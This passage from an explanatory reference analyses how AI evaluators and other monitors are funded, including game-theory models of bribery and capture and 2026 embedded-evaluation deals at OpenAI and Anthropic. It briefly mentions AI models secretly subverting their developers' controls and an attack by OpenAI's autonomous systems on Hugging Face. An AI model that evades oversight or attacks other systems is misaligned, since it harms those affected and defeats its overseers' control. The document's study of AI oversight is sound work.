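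As in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, the outcome depended on the starting mixture. When half the developers were safe at the start, the cycles continued indefinitely, but when 45% were safe, every developer became unsafe and every user refused to adopt anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than 1.17 million starting mixtures, and 38.6% of them ended that way. In simulations where players sometimes tried a new strategy at random, however, small populations could escape from universal defection.

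Cooperation also collapsed when information was too expensive or too unreliable, or when safety was too expensive. When the outlet was right 90% of the time, the limits were about 0.35 for the price of information and about 0.25 for the cost of safety.

The cycles point to a risk for any monitor that depends on subscriptions, since its income is lowest just after it has succeeded. An evaluator can't easily dismiss its specialists when products are safe and rehire them when products become dangerous again. This problem doesn't arise in Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model because its outlets have a fixed price and accuracy, and don't adapt, compete or go out of business. Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors adapt and compete, but they can't go out of business either.

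### Can the monitors cover their costs?

Neither Nakamura and Dieckmann's paper nor its supplement contains a break-even condition or a rule for closing a loss-making monitor. Monitors respond only to the difference between their payoffs, so if both lose the same amount, neither has a reason in the model to stop.

The following solvency check is this reference's own calculation, using their cost function with κ = 2 and γ = 0.01. Two identical monitors each serve half of the clients at a fee of 1/α. Even if every player subscribes, each monitor's income is at most 1/(2α). It breaks even when:

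0.01q / (1 − q) = 1/(2α)

Solving for q gives q = 1/(1 + 0.02α), the largest share of acts that a monitor can afford to watch. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for monitors that maximise their own income and so charge 2/α.

| α | Fee of 1/α | Income of each monitor | Most it can afford to watch | Most it can afford with a fee of 2/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 98% | 99% |
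| 5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 83% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 33% | 50% |

If only half of the players subscribe, the monitors' income halves. At the lower fee, they can then afford to watch 71% of acts when α = 10 and 20% when α = 100.

This is a serious problem because, under the equation for q, monitors don't watch less when competition reduces their income. In the earlier example they settled at q = 0.9 whatever the value of α, which costs each of them 0.09 per round. At α = 5 a monitor takes in 0.10 and makes a small profit, but at α = 10 it loses 0.04 per round, and at α = 100 it loses 0.085, nearly everything it spends. At this level of observation, monitors stay solvent only if α is below about 5.6.

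Weak competition can also make the fee too high for clients. In the earlier STERN example, also with q = 0.9, a client earned 8.55 before the fee and an unconditional cooperator earned 8.05. Clients would therefore stop subscribing if the fee went above 0.5, which happens when α is below 2. The examples leave a fairly narrow range of α, from 2 to about 5.6, in which clients want to pay and the fees cover the monitors' costs. The limits would move with other values of γ or κ, but strong competition would still push fees down without reducing what the monitors spend.

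STERN monitors are the most exposed, because their rule requires nearly complete observation, and costs climb fastest at that level. MILD monitors need less observation, but they lose to STERN monitors when the two compete.

The losses don't mean that monitoring is worth less than it costs. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) calculated the most that a population's members would rationally pay to keep a public monitor. In their model, when everyone judges privately under STERN, people disagree about who is good, cooperation collapses, and the average payoff is zero. A public monitor gives everyone the same verdicts and restores cooperation. People would therefore pay at most their entire gain from it, which is (b − c) multiplied by the rate at which they then help each other. With b = 10, c = 1 and a single judge who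 gets 5% of verdicts wrong, this comes to 8.55 per player per round. The competitive fee at α = 10 is 0.1, or about 1% of that.

Clients could comfortably pay enough to keep both monitors solvent, but neither monitor can charge more without falling behind the other. Kessinger and Plotkin avoid this problem with a compulsory tax. If N players each pay a fraction r of the maximum, which is 8.55 in the example, a monitor with Q members can give each member N × r × 8.55 / Q. The monitor gives a bad reputation to players it catches evading the tax. Evasion by players who otherwise cooperate doesn't spread as long as the chance of catching an evader is greater than r. To collect 0.1 per player, the monitor would need to catch just over 1% of evaders each round.

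Kessinger and Plotkin point out that the maximum would be much lower in a small community where gossip already keeps people reasonably honest. A tax-funded monitor with no rival can't lose its clients, so the population needs another way to make sure it does its job.

If one of the two monitors failed, the other might become solvent again without a tax. Observation costs the same however many clients there are, so two monitors watching the same players pay twice for much the same information. A single monitor serving everyone at a fee of 0.1 would take in 0.1 and could afford to watch 91% of acts, compared with 83% if it had to share the clients. *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods* gives some reason to expect a single survivor, because it found that competition between information products of different quality leads to high concentration, with the leading firm behaving almost like a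 monopoly even if others are free to enter. The survivor could pay its bills, but its clients' votes would no longer keep it watching, because they would have nobody else to vote for.

To stay open, a monitor that is losing money has to cut its costs or find other income. The obvious way to cut costs is by fabricating more of its reports, though clients who notice will leave. Donors could cover the shortfall, as they do at METR. So could those the monitor judges, who have a strong interest in its verdicts and often have more money than its clients.

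### What the result depends on

Competition for fees keeps Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors watching only under these conditions:

1. Non-payers get no information. If a monitor published its reports, or clients passed them on, conditional cooperators could act on them without subscribing, and the free-rider problem would return.

2. Payers are many and small. No single client can threaten a monitor by leaving, as one that supplied half of its income could.

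3. Fees do not depend on findings. A client pays β whether the monitor calls a player good or bad. The monitor has no reason to prefer one verdict to the other, apart from the effect on how useful its reports are.

4. Users choose the monitor. Votes come from the players who buy reports to decide whom to help. A player who is merely being judged has no say in who judges her, and can't replace a strict monitor with a lenient one.

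5. Users can tell which monitor serves them better. They compare average payoffs, which is feasible if they meet many partners and soon suffer from a bad report. If the harm is rare or takes years to appear, a monitor that invents its findings may look as good as one that does the work, and cheaper.

6. Observation needs no consent. The monitor decides how much to watch, and money is the only thing that limits it. Nobody can refuse it entry, restrict what it sees or withdraw access after an unwelcome verdict.

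7. No one bribes. Defectors have plenty to gain from a good reputation, but they can't buy one from a monitor. Nakamura and Dieckmann acknowledge this omission themselves.

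## What happens when the monitored can pay the monitor

An older model does allow the monitor to take money from the people he judges. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, set theirs at the Champagne fairs, the centre of international trade in Europe around 1200. Merchants there often exchanged promises to deliver goods or payment later. A merchant who broke his promise could go home, where the fair's judges could not seize his property. Milgrom and colleagues asked how a private judge, or "law merchant", could keep such merchants honest using only a record of unpaid damages.

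### A judge who keeps a record

In their model, no two merchants meet twice and outsiders can't see what happens in a trade. Each merchant earns 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. Without a judge, everyone cheats. With one, each trade has six steps:

1. Each merchant may ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. This query costs Q, part of which is the judge's fee. The judge and both merchants know who has asked.
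2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant may appeal to the judge if her partner cheated, at a cost of C, but only if she made a query first.
4. If the appeal is valid, the judge awards her damages.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Merchants won't trade honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. A cheat therefore pays the damages as long as they cost him no more than the profit he would otherwise lose on all his future trades.

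In one of their examples, the system just holds even though cheating earns 7 and honesty earns 1. A query costs 1/3, an appeal costs 3, and damages lose half their value on the way to the victim. A judge's award that costs the cheat 6 cancels his gain from cheating and gives the victim 3, just enough to make her appeal worthwhile. An honest merchant makes 2/3 per trade after the query. If he values each trade at 90% of the one before it, his future trades are together worth 6, so paying the damages is no worse for him than never trading again.

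### Why merchants pay for a query they could skip

When everyone is honest, a query only confirms what the merchant already expected. It mainly benefits other people, because merchants who check records deter cheating throughout the market. A merchant would therefore seem to do better by keeping the 1/3 that a query costs and free-riding on everyone else's checks.

A merchant pays for the query because it also gives her the right to appeal. Her partner knows whether she made the query, and if she didn't, he can safely cheat her. She would then earn nothing from the trade, instead of 2/3.

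Milgrom and colleagues describe this as bundling a service that benefits the individual with one that benefits the community. The bundle also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model of AI news outlets, users stopped paying for information once nearly all products were safe. By contrast, a merchant who stopped paying the judge would immediately lose her own protection, even if everyone else had become honest.

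### Extortion and bribes

The judge could demand a bribe from an honest merchant by threatening to report that she has unpaid judgments. Milgrom and colleagues show that she may refuse even if she cannot warn other merchants. She expects a judge who has extracted one payment to demand more before every later trade, until trading is worth nothing to her. If she refuses, she skips this trade and keeps the value of her future ones. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

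This requires future honest trade to be worth at least as much as a merchant could make by paying a tiny bribe, cheating her partner and never trading honestly again. With d as the value of the next trade relative to the present one, and T as the earnings from cheating an honest partner, the condition is:

(1 − Q) × d / (1 − d) ≥ T − Q

In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 6.67, so the condition fails. A judge could therefore extort small bribes, even though the system deters cheating between merchants. If trade becomes slightly more frequent, raising d from 0.90 to 0.91, the left side increases to 6.74 and merchants refuse to pay.

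Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be hardest to stop a merchant with an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. In the example, that merchant could make 6.67 by cheating his next partner, while the two queries for the trade cost 0.67 in total. He could offer the judge several times the usual fee and still profit.

Extortion and bribery harm different people. An extorted merchant knows what the judge has done and can withhold the judge's fee. When a cheat bribes the judge, the bribe harms his next trading partner, who can't tell whether the judge hid an old judgment or the cheat had never been caught before. An AI company that pays for a lenient report is in the cheat's position, and the people relying on the report are in the trading partner's.

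The model explains how a fee-funded judge could work, but the fairs, the best-known case, are doubtful evidence that private judges are enough. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Milgrom and colleagues also acknowledge that real merchants did not have to make queries. Instead, the fairs controlled entry, keeping out anyone in bad standing and locking up merchants caught cheating.

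### When shading a report pays

To shade a report is to make it kinder to the evaluated party than the evidence justifies. For a monitor that cares only about money, shading pays when:

g > p × L

In the capture inequality, g is what the monitor gains from the evaluated party, p is the chance that information users find out, and L is the future income the monitor loses if they do. The gain includes any bribe and any fees that the evaluated party would have withdrawn after an honest report.

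Suppose a monitor earns 3 million a year and looks five years ahead, so it has 15 million at stake. It is about to publish a critical report on one of its payers, which will stop paying if it does. If the monitor softens the report, there is a 10% chance that users find out and it loses all its income. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of having few payers.

| | A thousand small payers | Three large payers |
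|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee from each payer | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Gain from shading (five years of one payer's fees) | 15,000 | 5 million |
| Expected loss from shading | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Shading pays if the chance of exposure is below | 0.1% | 33% |

With a thousand payers, the monitor's expected loss from shading is 100 times the gain, but with three, it expects to gain 3.5 million by shading. In general, if there are n equal payers, the monitor profits from shading when the chance of exposure is below 1/n. The monitor's total income doesn't affect this threshold, because a larger income raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

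The calculation may overstate the three-payer monitor's incentive to be honest, since it assumes that all three payers leave after exposure. That is plausible under user-pays, where the people who rely on the findings pay for them. Under developer-pays, where the company being evaluated pays its evaluator directly, the other two payers may not mind a lenient evaluator. If exposure costs the monitor only one of its three payers, the loss L is 5 million, equal to the gain from shading, so shading is profitable unless exposure is certain.

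Having many payers protects a monitor from payers' threats to leave, but not from bribes. At a 10% chance of exposure, a bribe of more than 1.5 million is enough to buy a slanted report from the thousand-payer monitor. That could be small compared with the value of releasing a frontier model on time. The less likely exposure is, the smaller the bribe needed. If the monitor quietly drops an awkward test and outsiders have only a 1% chance of finding out, anything more than 150,000 is enough.

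One way to raise the price of bribing monitors is to make them put up money that they lose if they misbehave. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes such a scheme for auditors of "skills" (add-ons for language models). Auditors stake tokens and vote on each skill, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their stake. The paper's simulation had 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, and five of the 20 voted in each round. Over 600 rounds, fully honest auditors' holdings grew from 100 tokens to 189, while the malicious auditors lost nearly everything.

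The scheme treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of dishonesty, so it depends on most auditors being honest. If developers captured two of three evaluators, the scheme would fine the third. Frontier evaluators may also be unable to afford a large enough stake. In the three-payer example, the monitor would have to stake more than 35 million, almost twelve times its annual income, to make shading unprofitable.

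### Bribing a monitor funded by tax

A compulsory tax stops payers from leaving in protest, but they can still offer bribes. Kessinger and Plotkin include bribery in their model of a tax-funded public monitor. Each round, an outside audit has some chance of catching a corrupt member, who then loses his salary for that round. The smallest bribe he will accept is that salary multiplied by the chance of being caught. This is the capture inequality again, with one round's salary as the income at stake. If dismissal also cost him his later salaries, he would demand a larger bribe.

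In the earlier example of this model, players who cooperate earn 8.55 before tax. Suppose there are 1,000 players and one judge. A cheat who helps nobody, evades the tax and bribes the judge every round always has a good reputation, so he gets the full benefit of 10, minus the bribe. Cooperation survives only if the bribe exceeds the difference between 10 and an honest player's after-tax earnings.

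| Tax per player | Judge's salary | Honest player's earnings after tax | Smallest bribe that deters the cheat | Chance of catching a corrupt judge must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 8.45 | 1.55 | 1.55% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.55 | 2.45 | 0.25% |

A judge paid ten times as much needs about a sixth as much auditing, because he has more to lose. The lower tax equals the fee that competing monitors charged in the earlier example with α = 10. Competition that lowers fees can therefore make monitors cheaper to bribe as well as less solvent.

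Higher pay works less well against a cheat who bribes the judge only after the monitor catches him evading the tax. Honest players pay the higher tax every round, while this cheat rarely pays the higher bribe. Kessinger and Plotkin found that raising the tax helps only if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the number of players, the chance of catching a tax evader and the chance of catching a corrupt judge. With 1,000 players, a 10% chance of catching evaders and a 0.5% chance of catching the judge, the product is 0.5, so a higher tax makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the monitor caught half of the evaders, the product would be 2.5 and a higher tax would help.

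In the model, somebody audits the judge honestly and at no cost, which leaves open who monitors the auditor. Every player also has the same means. Kessinger and Plotkin acknowledge this and suggest that inequality encourages corruption, since wealthy people have more reason and more resources to avoid paying their share. The bribes in the table deter a cheat who can gain only 10 from a good reputation, but they would not deter a company with millions to gain.

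### Paying private regulators of AI

Under a proposal called regulatory markets, private firms would regulate AI companies. The government would set the targets and license the regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one of them. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how the government should top up the regulators' income so that they look hard for unsafe behaviour.

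In the model, a high-quality regulator invests in tools and talent and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time. It makes a loss of 1 even after collecting the companies' fees. A low-quality regulator detects nothing and breaks even. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe. They may always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator. An unsafe company develops its product faster and may win the market, but it risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches it slows it down.

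Bova and colleagues compared two government payments. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's profit when either payment is 1.2, the amount in their main simulations.

| What companies do | High quality, bounty | Low quality, bounty | High quality, vigilant payment | Low quality, vigilant payment |
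|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Bounties fail because the companies in the last row behave safely whenever a regulator is good enough to catch them, so the good regulator never collects a bounty. A larger bounty wouldn't change this. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing, and companies remained unsafe when society would have preferred them to be safe.

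Under the vigilant payment, a high-quality regulator earns 0.20 by deterring those same companies, while a low-quality one lets them misbehave and loses its payment. Many, but not all, regulators in the simulations therefore invested. If companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.20, while a high-quality one earns only 0.20. Regulators then cut their spending, and unsafe companies can return.

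The result depends on the government learning about failures that the regulator missed. If companies are safe only under good regulators and the government discovers a fraction m of the failures, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. Investing in quality is then worthwhile only if m times the payment is greater than 1. The government would have to discover more than 83% of the failures with a payment of 1.2, and more than 20% with a payment of 5. However, Bova and colleagues found that overly generous payments lead regulators to slow companies down even where the risks are low.

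A more serious limitation for the question of capture is that the model assigns companies to regulators, so a strict regulator does not lose clients. In the proposal, regulators compete for companies' business, and a company could look for a lenient one. The model also leaves out bribes. It shows how to pay a regulator that might be lazy, but not how to keep one independent of its customers.

### Commentators who live on their reputation

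Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, studied monitors that receive no fees at all. Journalists and other commentators recommend whether users should adopt a company's AI product. A commentator gains a reputational reward, R, for a correct recommendation and suffers damage, D, for an incorrect one. Investigating costs K and always reveals the truth. A commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability w. If a share y of users follow recommendations, investigating pays when:

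y × w × (R + D) > K

In the main example, w is 0.5 and D is 1. If all users follow recommendations, any positive reward R is enough when an investigation costs 0.5, but R must exceed 9 when it costs 5. If only half of the users follow recommendations, R must exceed 19 at the higher cost.

When rewards and damage were both small, commentators stopped investigating and more developers became unsafe. When investigation was worthwhile and commentators investigated developers, the developers became safe and government regulators stopped making an effort because they had little left to do. If commentators investigated the regulators instead, strong regulation was still necessary, but they gave regulators a reason to provide it.

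Balabanova and colleagues also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. When the reputational reward was high enough, the simulated commentators again investigated. But the prompts stated every payoff, so the result is better evidence of how those models respond to stated payoffs than of how journalists behave.

In the model, developers can't capture commentators by paying them, because no money passes from one to the other. The model relies on audiences finding out who was wrong. But if only 5% of products are unsafe, a commentator can call every product safe and be wrong just 5% of the time. R and D together would then have to be more than 20 times the cost of an investigation, even if every user followed the recommendations. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave biased outlets for later work, but note that bias might be more profitable.

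In both Balabanova and colleagues' model and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators earn more when users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. They therefore share developers' interest in adoption, whether or not the product is safe. Balabanova and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, regulation worked only if users withheld trust from developers whose regulators were ineffective.

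### Evaluators that sell tests to developers

Most of the newer models leave out the independent evaluator. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) includes only government regulators, AI companies and users. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with AI companies repeatedly and decide how closely to check them. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring and warns that companies may be able to shift growing risks onto their users.

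One simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) addresses the developer-pays problem more directly. The evaluator is a company with its own budget, funded partly by funders and partly by a fee for each model submitted. Developers choose how many models to submit. The paper compares this with real cases such as Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4.

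An evaluator that sells repeated attempts can help a paying developer without changing any scores. If the scores of 27 equally good model variants differed only by chance, the highest would, on average, be about two standard deviations above the mean. A developer that published only its highest score would look much better than one that could afford just one test.

In the simulations where language models made the decisions, one company, Apex, gained an average of about 8 percentage points of market share when submission fees partly funded the evaluator. Its safety allocation fell by 0.022, and average safety across all the companies fell by 0.011. Results from the simpler, rule-based version had suggested that market share would move towards companies that invested in safety. The falls in safety were small, and simulated companies run by language models are weak evidence about real ones,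 but there was no sign that the fees rewarded safer developers.

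## Who pays AI evaluators now, and what the payers control

Some developers pay for their own evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to fund evaluators from Accenture, a consulting company, who will work inside Anthropic. METR, however, takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is working unpaid at OpenAI. Even unpaid evaluators need access to a developer's unreleased models, records and staff, which only the developer can grant.

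OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations in the programme the company announced in November 2026: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models secretly work against their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release.

| Evaluator | Payer | Form of payment | Access | Right to publish |
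|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors; no fee from Anthropic | Donations, plus free use of Anthropic's models | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Publishes its conclusions; Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Direct funding | Planned to match an employee's | Not settled at the announcement |
| METR at OpenAI | Donors; no fee from OpenAI | Donations, plus free use of OpenAI's models | Model versions and records from one very large training run | Publishes; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
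| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; no fee from OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
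| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The internal workings of models, including during training | Will publish findings, though mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | Public budgets | Early versions of some models | Unclear |

In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes as testers of its o3 model. It said it had paid private consultants in some instances, but that the payment never depended on what they found. This removes the most obvious incentive to write a favorable report, but the developer still decides whom to hire next time, and a consultant can usually guess which kind of report leads to more work.

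### Donors and governments

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so refusing developers' money hasn't stopped it from raising large sums.

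Some of METR's money comes from public bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The European payment is a small example of user-pays funding, because the office relies on the methods it is paying for.

AI companies also give METR free tokens, the units by which they measure use of their models. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the November assessment of the company. They took no payment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data.

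MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. When asked how auditors could finance such work at scale, Brundage raised the idea of pooled industry funding.

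The government institutes need developers' cooperation, though not their money. OpenAI wrote in its survey response that it "granted early access" to versions of o3. The American institute tested the model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities. The British one tested its cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, its ability to act on its own, and an early version of its safeguards. Kessinger and Plotkin's tax-funded monitor could judge anyone in the population, whereas these institutes could test an unreleased model only after its developer gave them access.

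### What OpenAI's agreements allow

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR reports that the promise followed a similar pledge by Anthropic and an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The four agreements came two months later. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. He found that plausible but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise. If he is right, a developer can meet the accord's pledge on outside evaluators without giving them anything close to an employee's access.

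Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) contains some of the most detailed terms. It describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will ask whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

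OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

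Under the terms, NPR reports, assessors must also involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms still make it hard for an employee to report a problem in confidence, because the company will learn of the conversation before it happens.

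In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out the terms of a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The review is due to start in early December 2026. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

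The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. An outsider's report would be most useful for these models, because nobody outside the company can test them independently. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and insurers, customers and the public will have to rely on the committee to act on any bad result.

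METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire is closer to a supplier. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale gives an evaluator's owners a reason to please the buyer, and no rule about fees would remove it. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its owners highly value staying separate.

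### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator with inside access can do work that donors want to fund, journalists want to report and specialists want to join. Developers therefore give an evaluator something of value when they grant it access, even if they pay it nothing.

A well-funded evaluator could replace free tokens by buying them at the normal price, at least for models on sale. But only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Anthropic model or interviews with the people who trained it. METR staff have described companies' willingness to share access and information as a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity.

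Under the capture inequality, shading a report is profitable if the gain exceeds the expected loss from exposure, and the value of access can be counted in that gain as a sum of money. Suppose an evaluator receives 10 million a year from donors and nothing from developers. If a large developer shut it out, donors would give 20% less because the evaluator would have less to show them. Over five years, keeping that developer's goodwill is worth 10 million, while exposure as a biased evaluator would cost all 50 million in donations. Shading is therefore profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. In this invented example, a developer that pays nothing has as much influence over the evaluator as one of five equal paying customers would.

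Evaluators are likely to become more dependent on AI companies for access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures as well as on the model. If that argument is right, useful evaluation requires access that outsiders can't get by buying the product.

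A developer can also steer an evaluation by choosing what it covers. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests in areas that included long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the work as open-ended and says the outside teams used their own methods. The teams could reach their own conclusions about the areas they tested, but the tests produced no findings on other areas.

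Anthropic's relationship with METR is evidence that a developer won't always punish criticism by withdrawing access. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

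That work led to public criticism in May 2026, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

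Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote an updated review to cover the expected changes. METR published both versions, explained the differences and told readers to rely on the original. If it had published only the updated review, Anthropic could have fixed the faults and readers would have seen no mention of them.

Five months after this criticism, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Lorica notes that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the November assessment. But Anthropic had given more access to an evaluator that had recently embarrassed it. This one case can't show how a developer would react to a finding that threatened a major release, where much more money would be at stake.

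### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture combines payment, access and a wider business relationship. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards.

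Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. Reuters combined the two sums in its headline, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, each company's investment would be at least $200 million a year, more than METR would raise in a year at its recent pace. These are expected investments in capacity, so $1 billion is not the price of Anthropic's evaluations.

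Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither was available yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic has thus accepted much of the critics' case against developers paying their own evaluators, and has gone ahead for lack of an alternative.

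Anthropic and Accenture already did a great deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). The companies also agreed to invest together in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture to design products for particular industries. By the time of the evaluation agreement, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

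Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt the products that Faculty will evaluate. After a harsh report, it could lose the evaluation contract, and its clients could hesitate to buy Claude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Accenture earned 50 million a year from the contract and 450 million from its other Claude business. Having someone other than Anthropic pay for the evaluation would address only the smaller part of the conflict, because 90% of the income at risk would still depend on Claude's success.

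There are also reasons to expect honest work from Accenture. It is much larger than a specialist evaluator, so losing one client would threaten it less. It also has more to lose from a scandal, because it sells its judgment to other companies, which would blame it if it recommended a model it knew to be unsafe. And it does not depend on Anthropic alone for its AI business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before Anthropic's. That makes it easier for Accenture to criticise Claude in particular, though perhaps not to say that companies should slow down their use of AI.

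The payments and the consulting business are evidence that Faculty had an opportunity to soften its findings, but they don't show that it did. To judge that, a reader would need Faculty's reports and some idea of what it left out.

### The dispute over donors

METR and its allies present donations as a way to stay independent of the companies they assess. In the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November), Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that donations recreate the same conflict indirectly, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He was responding to an open letter on embedded evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations.

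Much of the money comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good and has long been interested in risks from AI. Bak-Coleman's examples of staff ties include Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now runs the organisation Guidelight. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

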